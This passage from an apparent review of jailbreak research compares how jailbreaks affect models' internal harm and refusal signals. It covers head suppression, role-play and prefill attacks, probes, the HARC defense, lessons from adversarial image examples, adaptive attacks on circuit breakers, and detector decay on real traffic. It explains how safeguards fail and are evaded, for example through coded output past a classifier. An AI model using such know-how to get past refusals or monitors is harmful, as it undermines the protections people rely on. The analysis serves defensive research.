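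Attacks suppressed a group of attention heads concentrated in the early layers, while another group in the middle layers became more active. When Yin and colleagues suppressed the early heads directly, Llama-3 answered nearly all the plain harmful requests it had refused. Suppressing the same number of random heads rarely had this effect. They don't claim that every real attack works this way, but the result shows that suppressing a small set of heads can make a model stop refusing.

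They conclude that the middle layers keep a robust signal of harm, but under attack, average activity in these layers was 44% lower on Llama-2 and 28% lower on Llama-3 than with plain harmful prompts. The average also didn't distinguish activity that favored refusal from activity that opposed it, so strong opposition to refusal would have counted as a surviving signal.

The middle-layer heads may have been detecting the jailbreak wrapper rather than harm. When Yin and colleagues traced the heads' activity to individual tokens, the harmful request contributed little to either group. The wrapper lowered the early heads' activity by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the middle-layer heads' activity by about as much. Putting harmless requests in the same wrappers would show whether the heads distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

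Yin and colleagues also built a detector from a broader set of components. On WildJailbreak, it had an F1 score of 0.943 with Llama-3, compared with 0.888 for the model's own refusals. With Llama-2, it did no better than the refusals. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts in jailbreak wrappers, so a detector that responds only to the wrapper should do badly there if the test sample contained enough of them. But the whole detector's score doesn't show what the middle-layer heads contribute.

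### How attack, token position and readout change the answer

These studies differ in what they measured as well as in what they found.

| Study | Where it measured | What it measured | Result for successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | End of the user's turn, middle layer | Similarity to a harmfulness direction | Lower on most models |
| Lin and colleagues | Last input token, final layer | Position between harmful and harmless prompts | Closer to harmless |
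| Yin and colleagues | End of the user's turn, middle layers | Amount of activity along the refusal direction | Reduced but still present |
| Chua and colleagues | End of the request, late layer | Strength along a harmfulness direction | Strong for role-play, weak for rewording and code |

Token position probably explains much of the disagreement. Ball and colleagues measured harmfulness near the token position where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all the instruction's tokens, the drop shrank on every model except MPT 7B.

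Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, compared positions more directly. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammar and output format, and they put both into the same role-play wrappers. Let r be the average difference in activation between harmful and harmless requests without the wrapper, and let d be the same difference with it. Their score is

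ρ = (d·r) / ‖r‖².

A score of 1 means the wrapper preserved the original difference, and 0 means nothing remains along the direction of that difference. If r is (4, 0) and d is (3, 1), the score is 12/16, or 0.75. If d is instead (1, 2), the score is 0.25.

Chowdhury and colleagues found that when role-play turned a refusal into an answer, the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests remained strong at the request but weakened at the tokens just before the answer. Where they could compare the two outcomes, the difference was weaker for requests the model answered than for those it still refused. The role-play wrapper alone can't explain this, because the harmless requests had the same wrapper. Reversing selected internal changes just before the answer restored refusal on held-out requests.

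Part of the preservation occurs because each token's activations depend only on the text up to that token. Wrapper text after the request therefore can't alter the activations at the request itself.

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) shows that a probe's results depend on which tokens it reads. Doda trained a probe on plain prompts and applied it only to the final token. On Llama-3.1-8B, it caught 95% of plain harmful requests and 72% of the same requests in jailbreak wrappers. In every missed prompt where Doda could locate the original request, the same probe flagged tokens in the request itself. Those flags are poor evidence that the model had detected the harm, because flagging a prompt whenever any token scored high also flagged all of XSTest's safe prompts.

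Doda then compared the whole sequence of activations with typical sequences for plain harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama, this method caught 236 of the 250 missed jailbreaks and flagged 9.5% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 23% for the original probe. The tests included no harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, so the method may partly be detecting the wrappers.

Token position can't explain the whole disagreement, since Chua and colleagues measured all three attacks at the same token and found different patterns. Their role-play result agrees with Chowdhury and colleagues' result. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also found that different attacks weakened different safety-related heads in Llama-2. A general claim that jailbreaks preserve the harm signal, or that they erase it, is therefore likely to be wrong for some attacks.

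The layer where a direction is measured also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide around layer 12 and separate only in later layers. Yin and colleagues took their refusal direction from layer 12 of the closely related Llama-3-8B. At that depth, a measurement along one direction probably captures some of the other, so it can't show clearly whether the harmfulness signal or the refusal signal remains.

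### A harm signal that the model does not act on

Prefilled answers are better than other attacks for testing whether a model can represent harm without using that representation, because the supplied text comes after the prompt and can't change how the model represents it. In Kwon's main experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, prefilling answers cut refusal of harmful prompts from 100% to 3%. A probe that read the last token of the prompt still flagged every harmful prompt and no ordinary harmless ones.

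The probe received exactly the same activations with and without the attack, so its perfect score shows only that it could separate AdvBench from ordinary instructions, not that it can withstand attacks in general. On XSTest, it flagged 12% of safe prompts and gave unsafe ones an average score of only 0.49, compared with 0.97 on AdvBench. A jailbreak that changes the prompt could also change the activations the probe receives.

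Kwon next tried to restore refusal by adding the harm direction to the model's activations. The best setting restored refusal on 83% of harmful prompts but also made the model refuse 40% of harmless ones, so a signal can be excellent for detecting harm and still control refusal poorly.

Refusal rates depended heavily on where the direction was added. Adding it at every token made the model refuse 58% of harmful prompts and 40% of harmless ones. Adding the same direction at the same strength only during the answer made it refuse 48% of harmful prompts and 12% of harmless ones. Kwon's explanation is that adding the direction at every token also changes how the model interprets harmless prompts, so that it takes them to be harmful.

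Random directions of the same size restored refusal on an average of 14% of harmful prompts, so the harm direction had a real effect of about 34 percentage points. But individual random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, and some matched or beat the harm direction, so using only one as a control could have been badly misleading.

A broader change to the model's state worked better. Kwon calculated the average difference between the model's state when it refused and its state under the attack, then added this difference early in the answer. On held-out prompts, refusal returned in 74% of cases, compared with none for a random change, while refusal of harmless prompts rose only from 12% to 18%. The added difference corrects for the attack's effects but doesn't necessarily add information about harm, and the model still had to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

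The attack seems to work mainly because language models normally continue the text they are given, rather than because it switches off a safety mechanism. When Kwon reduced the influence of the supplied opening on the rest of the answer, harmful content also fell in a version of the model without safety training, from 64% to 25% of answers. The harm signal was present but had too little influence on the rest of the answer.

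When a weaker opening led the model to refuse some of 70 harmful prompts and answer the others, the strength of the harm signal still predicted which ones it would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72. Kwon also found that the model refused every AdvBench request tested, whether or not the request contained alarming words. The model also refused 59% of XSTest's safe prompts, so alarming wording could still cause it to refuse a harmless request.

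These experiments used small models, mostly with fewer than four billion parameters. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that in models that reason in writing before they answer, refusal depends on both the activations and the written reasoning. Changing the activations had less effect when the reasoning stayed the same. An experiment on one internal direction can therefore miss much of what controls the answer in these models.

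### Training refusal to follow the harm signal

If a model already represents harm, a defense might only need to connect that signal to refusal. Chua and colleagues designed HARC to do this. For a harmful training prompt, part of the loss is

L = max(0, m − p_h) + max(0, m − p_r),

where p_h and p_r measure the strength of the harmfulness and refusal signals and m is the target for both. The loss reaches zero once both signals are strong enough. For harmless prompts, a corresponding loss discourages both. HARC applies the same idea while the model writes its answer, in case the prompt itself didn't activate the harm signal.

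The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, for Llama-3.1-8B. The first four columns of numbers are attack success rates in percent, and the last is the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused.

| Training | PAIR | Persuasion | DeepInception | Computer code | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0 | 65.5 | 24.5 | 35.0 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.7 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
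| HARC | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 3.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning stopped the PAIR attack at least as well as HARC did, so HARC's resistance to PAIR isn't evidence that its new loss helps. HARC's clearest advantage was refusing far fewer safe prompts. Some of this may come from another part of its training, which keeps answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's. But the new loss probably helped too, because applying it to both prompts and answers reduced over-refusal more than applying it to either alone.

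HARC did worst against the code-based attack, which left almost no harm signal in the prompt. Chua and colleagues had expected this because HARC only strengthens an existing signal. They didn't test attacks designed with knowledge of the defense.

The loss doesn't guarantee that refusal depends on the harm signal. It rewards the model for making the harm and refusal signals strong on the same training prompts, and the model could raise each one in response to some other feature, such as an alarming subject. The two signals would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

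### What an intervention on a defense would have to show

To find out whether a defense uses harmfulness, researchers would have to intervene on the defended system. Finding a harm signal in the original model isn't enough, because the defense may not use it. A separate classifier, for example, has its own activations and can't use the chatbot's representations unless it receives them. Circuit breakers change a model's internal states, but their rerouting loss doesn't show which feature of the training text the model learned to respond to.

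Researchers could use the bakery's four prompts to look for a signal that separates the recipe request from the question about opening hours, both when customers ask plainly and when they use a story. They would then swap that signal between the two requests while keeping the story the same. If the defense uses the signal, it should start blocking the question about opening hours and stop blocking the recipe request. Swapping a signal that marks the story, or making a random change of the same size, should have much less effect.

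The same intervention on the undefended model would show what the defense added. If that model already responded as strongly, the connection between harm and refusal can't be attributed to the defense. The defense may still have improved protection in another way, such as by lowering the threshold for refusal.

To support a claim about cross-attack transfer, researchers also need to remove the harm signal and test the defense on attack families it didn't train on. If the defense stops those attacks because it detects harm, it should lose most of its advantage over the undefended model. If the advantage remains, either the defense relies on something else or the researchers removed only part of the signal. The second possibility is serious because, in Kwon's results, a single direction captured much less of what controlled refusal than the full change in the model's state did.

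## What image classifiers taught about robustness to unseen attacks

Image classifiers, which assign a picture to a class such as "dog" or "truck", had a similar problem years before chatbot jailbreaks. Around 2013, researchers discovered adversarial examples, pictures with changes that people barely notice but that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Many proposed defenses stopped the known attacks and then failed against new ones.

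In most of these studies, the attacker may change a picture only within a fixed limit, meant to keep the correct label the same. Common limits cap either the change to each pixel or the total change over all pixels. Other attacks rotate or bend the picture. Much of the work uses two small datasets, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's color photographs.

The standard defense is adversarial training, which generates attacks on the classifier during training and trains it to label the attacked images correctly. R2D2 applies the same idea to a language model.

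### Detectors that caught familiar attacks

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors designed to flag adversarial images. They tested them first against an attacker who didn't know about the detector, then against one who knew everything about it.

Two of the detectors, trained on examples of attacked digits, caught about 98% of new ones when the attacker didn't know about the detectors. They also showed a form of cross-attack transfer, since detectors trained on attacks that aimed for any wrong label also caught attacks that aimed for a particular one. But when Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and the detector together, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than before. Secrecy didn't help much, since an attacker who knew the method but had to train a separate copy on different data still succeeded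 98% of the time.

A third detector looked for statistical patterns that seemed to mark attacked digits. Carlini and Wagner traced these patterns to faint marks the attacks had left at the image edges, which are nearly always black in MNIST. The patterns vanished on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such borders. The detector had relied on an artifact of the dataset, and an attacker could evade the detector by leaving the edges alone. A perplexity filter similarly relies on the gibberish in a GCG suffix.

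The attacker with full knowledge evaded all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two made attacks noticeably harder only on simple datasets.

### Defenses that only blocked the search

An attack usually alters an image by following the gradient, which measures how the classifier's error responds to each pixel. A defense can make the gradient useless without making the classifier more reliable. The attack then fails even though many images that would fool the classifier still exist.

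*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference, all of which their designers claimed could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the defense. Seven of the nine depended on a missing, misleading or random gradient. New attacks that worked around this defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

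One of the six defenses replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of on-off values. Its inventors measured 50% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 photographs, but a new attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0%. Adding adversarial training to the defense had seemed to raise accuracy to 80%, but under the new attack it was 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone. The defense had apparently weakened the attack used in training, so the classifier never learned to resist a strong one.

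The other two defenses used adversarial training without hiding the gradient, and their claims held up. But even the better one labeled only 47% of attacked photographs correctly.

Athalye and colleagues also describe signs that an attack is too weak. For example, an attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, because they could replace it with a picture of something else. If the success rate stays below 100%, the attack has failed to find changes that must exist. A low attack success rate against a jailbreak defense can likewise reflect a weak attack.

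By 2020, nearly every new defense came with tests against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen such defenses and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what had been claimed. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense, without working out how to change it for the new one.

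One of the thirteen defenses was a detector that assumed attacked pictures react unusually to random noise. That was true of existing attacks, whose pictures the classifier misclassified either barely or with abnormal confidence. Tramèr and colleagues made attacked pictures that the classifier treated like ordinary ones, and the detection rate fell from a claimed 71.4% to 0%.

Another defense had been tested partly with attacks prepared on a separately trained network. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked it directly, its accuracy on attacked pictures fell from a claimed 50% to 0.16%. They note that even the best attacks prepared on another network typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy. Jailbreak tests that replay old prompts have the same weakness.

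No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defenses, so adding more standard attacks to a test would have been a poor substitute for studying how each defense worked.

### Robustness to one kind of change and not another

Image researchers also measured transfer between attacks directly. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained classifiers on each of five kinds of attack, then tested them against all five kinds at six or seven strengths each, 32 attacks in total. Three kinds put different limits on the changes to pixels, one altered the picture in the mathematical form used by JPEG compression, and one bent it as if it were printed on rubber.

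Training against the bending attack transferred poorly. When the bending was strong, training generally improved accuracy against strong bending but reduced it against all the other kinds of attack. Training with two of the pixel limits transferred considerably. Training with a limit on the overall size of the change protected almost as well against per-pixel changes as training on those directly, and it protected better than per-pixel training against every other kind of attack.

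Kang and colleagues also show that the choice of attack strengths can distort the comparison. When they deliberately used unequal ranges, two attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results. A jailbreak test has the same problem if one attack family gets many more attempts than another, or starts from a much higher success rate on the undefended model.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in one simple setting, no single classifier can resist several kinds of attack at once. In this setting, each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and many weak features that each correlate only slightly with it.

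Suppose a classifier can use one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, each weak feature averaging 0.02 in the direction of the label, with random variation of about 1. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their sum averages 200 with a typical variation of 100, so it has the right sign about 98% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.04 can move the sum by 400 and reverse it, but barely affects the strong feature. An attacker who may change the features by a total of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the first attacker but not the second, and one that relies on the weak features does the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can average more than 50% accuracy against the two attackers, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

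A similar but less extreme conflict appeared with real pictures. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs under two kinds of attack, per-pixel noise and small rotations and shifts.

| Adversarial training | Average over the two attacks | Attacker picks the better attack for each picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Noise only | 40.0 | 8.7 |
| Rotations and shifts only | 41.3 | 0.0 |
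| Both | 72.4 | 65.7 |

The classifier trained on rotations and shifts scored about 83% against those and 0% against noise. An attacker who can choose the attack would use noise and defeat it every time, even though its average of 41.3% suggests partial robustness. An average over jailbreak families can mislead in the same way, since a real attacker doesn't pick a family at random.

Training on both attacks helped a great deal, but mixing the two at reduced strength lowered accuracy further, from 65.7% to 56.0%. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. A classifier can therefore resist two attacks separately and still be weaker against their combination, which supports testing jailbreak defenses on new combinations of known tactics.

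The digit classifiers also show that robustness need not come from a better understanding of the task. Tramèr and Boneh inspected a network trained against per-pixel noise and found that its first layer had learned to ignore any brightness below a threshold. Since most of each picture is black, this removed most of the noise, but it has little to do with the shapes of digits. The thresholds also hid the gradient from attacks that change a few pixels a lot, so the network seemed to resist those attacks until Tramèr and Boneh used ones that don't need a gradient.

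### Predictive features that people do not perceive

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label. This differs from the natural explanation that adversarial examples exploit random flaws in a network.

They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label y, which is +1 or −1:

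E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where x is a picture and E is the average over all pictures. A feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose a feature averages 0.2 for dogs, labeled +1, and −0.2 for cats, labeled −1. The feature times the label then averages 0.2, so the feature is useful on ordinary pictures. If an attacker can shift the feature by 0.5 in either direction, that average can fall to −0.3, and the feature points to the wrong label. Ordinary training doesn't discourage a classifier from using this feature, because it rewards anything that predicts the label.

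To test this account, Ilyas and colleagues took a picture of, for example, a dog, altered it very slightly so that an ordinary classifier called it a cat, and labeled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels. They chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule, such as always relabeling dogs as cats, in another. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 and on a simplified version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

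| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The new network learned to recognize real cats from the altered pictures, which it could not have done if the alterations had merely exploited one network's flaws. The added patterns must therefore also occur in ordinary pictures of cats. The fixed-rule version is the more demanding test, because a network that learned from what people can see would have learned to call dogs "cats" and done badly on ordinary pictures. The network trained on that version was 43.7% accurate on ordinary pictures, compared with 10% for guessing.

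Later work has narrowed the conclusion. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had built adversarial examples that don't use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of a particular network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile features are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless patterns in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter standard, under which these features, if they are as useful as natural ones, should be enough on their own for a model to learn good general representations.

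The result suggests that jailbreak defenses may have a problem that most transfer tests can't reveal. Unlike a shortcut such as recognizing the source dataset, which fails when the source changes, a fragile but predictive feature keeps working on new datasets, new kinds of harm and even new attack families, as long as nobody deliberately alters it. For instance, harmful requests might share a pattern of phrasing across every public benchmark. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe caught most plain harmful prompts but none from an attack that searched for ways past it, so it behaved as if it relied on such features.

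Ilyas and colleagues also use these features to explain why an attack tuned on one classifier often works on another. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar fragile features. Two jailbreak filters trained on the same public data could therefore fail on the same prompts, and agreement between them would be weak evidence that either had learned harmfulness.

### Classifiers that ignore too much

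A classifier can err by keeping its answer when the correct label changes, as well as by changing its answer when the correct label stays the same. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) constructed images with completely different content to which a good ImageNet classifier assigned exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes. They attribute this partly to ordinary training, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the relevant evidence.

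Training a classifier to resist attacks can make it more likely to ignore changes that should alter its answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case, a classifier that gives every picture the same label. This classifier is useless, but it is perfectly robust by the usual definition because no attack can change its answer.

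*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) found the same fault in serious defenses. One digit classifier came with a proof that, for at least 87% of test pictures, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could make it give a wrong answer. But a change of that size can turn one digit into another. One researcher edited 50 digits by hand within this limit. For 88% of them, at least 70% of the people who labeled the result agreed on a new digit. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the edited pictures.

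On another 100 pictures, altered automatically, the same classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's judgment of the altered picture only 63% of the time. The proof was correct, but it rested on the false assumption that no alteration within the limit could change the true label.

When digits had been altered so that people read them differently, an undefended classifier gave the label people gave 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five defended classifiers. The more change a classifier had learned to withstand, the worse it did. Training that also rotated and shifted the digits helped, but the most robust classifiers still did worse than the undefended one.

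A jailbreak defense makes the same mistake when it refuses both the harmful and the harmless version of a prompt. The Llama 2 model trained only on harmful requests in wrappers often did this. Adding harmless requests in wrappers to its training largely fixed the problem, and worked better than rotating and shifting the digits did.

The difference between 96% and 63% also matters for scoring transfer tests. These tests usually keep the label "harmful" after an attack has rewritten the request. If the rewriting removed the harm, as may have happened with some past-tense questions, a defense that still refuses gets credit for robustness, so someone has to judge whether the rewritten prompt is still harmful.

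It is hard to choose a limit on changes to an image that ensures the correct label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Similarly, a rule that identified exactly which rewordings leave a request harmful would already be a detector of harmfulness.

### Where the comparison with jailbreaks breaks down

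The image results don't carry over directly to jailbreaks, because the two kinds of attacker face different constraints. Jailbreak defenses have the harder task in some respects. An image defender usually knows how much the attacker may change the image, so adversarial training can search that range for the worst case. A jailbreak can be any text, in any language and at any length, so there is no comparable range to search, and a proof like the one for the digit classifier would cover few of the possible attacks.

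Jailbreak defenders also have an advantage. The attackers in most of the image studies had full access to the classifier, while the user of a hosted chatbot can only send prompts and read the answers. This limit makes attacks take more work, although Carlini and Wagner's results with a separately trained copy suggest that it may not provide much protection.

The most important difference between image attacks and jailbreaks is that an image attack succeeds as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label, while a jailbreak has to produce harmful content that the attacker can use. Wording that hides the request from a filter may also keep the model from understanding it. Successful answers must also contain much the same information however much the prompts vary, so a defense that reads the output has something more stable to detect.

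One experiment on a narrower problem fits this reasoning. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense set-ups against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model, adapting over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that didn't fail was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

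A secret, however, is a particular piece of text that the defender knows in advance, while harmful instructions can be worded in countless ways. Attackers got past one of Anthropic's output classifiers by having the model answer in coded language, and a conversation can spread harmful content over many innocent-looking answers. Even if the attacker always needs the same information, an output defense still has to recognize harm in unfamiliar forms, though the attacker has less control over the model's answer than over the prompt.

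### Learning a concept and learning it robustly

Some defenses for language models have since failed in similar ways. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found a stronger attack that succeeded against circuit-breaker models 100% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that twelve published defenses failed against attacks adapted to them.

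Failure against an adaptive attacker doesn't show that these defenses never learned what harmful content is. Such a test measures the worst case, and a defense can do very well on average and still fail in the worst case. Suppose every harmful request has 100 possible wordings and a filter catches 97 of them. The filter catches 97% of harmful requests when the wordings are chosen at random, but an attacker who can try all 100 wordings gets every request through.

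Whether the filter has learned harmfulness depends on why it misses the other three. These misses may be isolated mistakes by an otherwise good detector. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, even classifiers that make almost no errors on ordinary examples have adversarial examples, and that different classifiers share some of them. If the filter's misses are of this kind, a successful attack is little evidence of what it has learned.

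Alternatively, the filter may have relied all along on a feature that merely accompanies harm, and the three wordings lack it. The relabeling experiment suggests a way to test which explanation is right. Researchers could collect harmful prompts that an attack has disguised as harmless and harmless prompts altered to look harmful to the defense. They could then train a new detector on these prompts, using the defense's mistaken verdicts as labels, and test it on ordinary prompts. If it did well, the attack would have changed features that predict harm in ordinary text but can be changed without changing the harm. If it did no better than chance, the attack would more likely have exploited flaws specific to that defense.

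How hard the attacker had to work also matters. GPT-4o failed on past-tense requests, mostly on the first attempt, which is stronger evidence of a narrow concept than a failure that took a long search tuned to one model. Schwinn and Geisler's attack manipulates the model's internal numbers, which a chatbot user can't do, and they caution that their findings may not carry over directly to more realistic attacks. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how circuit breakers handle ordinary harmful text.

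A single attack that reliably gets harmful content past circuit breakers is much better evidence against the original argument for them than against their reported success rates. Zou and colleagues' premise that the harmful representation doesn't depend on the attack is a claim about the worst case, not just the average success rate. One such attack is enough to show that the defense had not disrupted every internal route to harmful content. The low success rates in their attack table can still be accurate for the attacks they ran.

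Surviving adaptive attacks wouldn't prove that a defense had learned harmfulness either. The digit classifier really was robust to one kind of noise, but only because of a trick, the brightness threshold. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every request would survive any jailbreak. An adaptive test supports the claim that a defense has learned harmfulness only if the defense also answers harmless prompts that resemble the attacks.

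## Evidence from real traffic and deployed classifiers

Researchers choose both the attacks and the harmless prompts in a laboratory test, but a public chatbot receives whatever its users send. Some users try jailbreaks that no researcher included, most send harmless prompts more varied than any benchmark's, and what they send changes from month to month. A shortcut that held in the training data is more likely to fail under these conditions. Real traffic comes without labels, though, so researchers have to add constructed data or settle for counting how often a defense raises an alarm.

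### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studies how detectors' performance changes over time, using prompts dated from February to December 2023. The dataset contains 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations, and about 3,900 jailbreaks. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked these by hand.

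Piet and colleagues simulated use for the other 3,000, based on visitors' votes on wrappers at the website JailbreakChat, which 188 archived copies of the site record over time. For each day, they drew ten of the 76 wrappers they had collected, favoring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest. Nearly all the wrappers came without a request, so they added one at random from a single pool of harmful questions. The wrappers therefore change over the ten months, but the kinds of request do not.

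When a detector was trained on the first month of data and left unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks overall. Retraining it every week raised this to 99.7%, whether people labeled the new prompts or the detector labeled them itself.

Self-labeling worked because the wrappers changed gradually, so each week's detector could still label most of the next week's prompts correctly. It worked less well when the detector started with only one week of human-labeled data. In that case, weekly self-labeling caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% for human labels. Monthly self-labeling caught 95.6%, about the same as never retraining.

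### What the decay implies

A detector that responds to the harm in a request should get worse only slowly if only the wrappers change. The requests came from the same pool throughout, so new kinds of request can't explain the decline. Either the detector relied partly on the wrappers, or the newer wrappers hid the requests better.

Piet and colleagues searched WildChat for prompts that drew toxic answers, but they relabeled only the 54 that contained a jailbreak. Harmful requests without a wrapper still counted as benign, so training on these labels favored relying on wrappers, and a perfect detector of harm would have been marked wrong on those requests. The detector's decay is therefore weak evidence about how the performance of a detector trained to recognize harm would change over time.

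Slow decay wouldn't show that a detector had learned harmfulness either. Suppose a detector catches every attack in a familiar wrapper and, by recognizing the request, a share h of attacks in unfamiliar ones. If a share n of all attacks use unfamiliar wrappers, it misses

n(1 − h).

A detector that catches every familiar wrapper but never recognizes the harmful request inside would miss 5.5% of attacks if 5.5% of them used unfamiliar wrappers. A detector that also recognizes 90% of harmful requests would have the same miss rate if 55% of attacks used unfamiliar wrappers. Popular wrappers can stay in use for months, so the share of attacks that use unfamiliar ones may well be small.

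Piet and colleagues also tested the retrained detector on GCG and AutoDAN, neither of which appears in the dataset. Among prompts that drew a harmful answer, it caught 14% of GCG attacks and 10% of AutoDAN attacks, so h was low for these wrappers.

Their second detector extracts the wrapper from a suspicious prompt, combines it with ten known harmful questions, and checks whether a language model answers them, so it does not rely on familiar wording. It caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks, and its performance on the main dataset stayed constant over the ten months. But because it tests whether a wrapper defeats a model's refusals, it can also do well without judging whether the original request is harmful.

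In a real deployment, the requests change along with the wrappers. To separate the effects of these changes, an evaluator could test the defense on old requests in new wrappers and new requests in old wrappers. A detector of harm should do well on the old requests, even if it misses some new kinds of harm, whereas a detector of wrappers should do better on the new requests because their wrappers are familiar.

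### False alarms when harm is rare

When harmful prompts are rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the false positive rate. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful and a detector catches 90% of harmful prompts with a 1% false positive rate. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless prompts, so only about 8% of its alarms (90 of 1,089) are correct.

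| False positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 prompts | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

Developers therefore have to set thresholds that let nearly all harmless prompts through. In their November 2026 study, Tehabsim and colleagues measured how many attacks detectors still catch at such thresholds. They tested four detectors that read a model's internals, plus a perplexity filter, on four open models and twelve attack families. The harmless prompts came from WildChat and ToxicChat, another collection of real users' prompts.

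They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, the set of harmless instructions. At those thresholds, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations flagged more than 5% of harmless prompts from WildChat. The table shows results for a linear probe, in percent except for AUROC. Attack detection is the average over the twelve families.

| Model | AUROC | ToxicChat prompts wrongly flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, 5% ToxicChat threshold | Attacks caught, 1% ToxicChat threshold |
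|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 19.8 | 95.4 | 70.5 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 12.4 | 88.0 | 68.3 | 41.6 |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 16.6 | 76.5 | 50.6 | 28.6 |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 16.4 | 76.5 | 40.3 | 18.8 |

On Llama-2, the probe seemed to catch 95% of attacks, but at that threshold it also flagged a fifth of real users' harmless prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold to flag about 1% of those prompts, the probe caught 36% of attacks. At that false-positive rate, the highest average detection rate for any of the internal detectors was 41.6%, on Llama-3.

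Part of the problem is that the probe's harmless training examples also included prompts from Dolly. New Dolly prompts got unusually low scores, so real users' prompts scored high by comparison. The probe had partly learned what one source of harmless text looks like, the same weakness that leave-one-dataset-out testing exposed in other probes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity filter, which doesn't learn from harmless examples, also flagged 12% to 17% of harmless ToxicChat prompts.

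The detection rates measure the share of attack prompts caught, not the harm prevented. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that HarmBench's judge had marked harmful and found that only three contained harmful content someone could act on.

### One request behind hundreds of attacks

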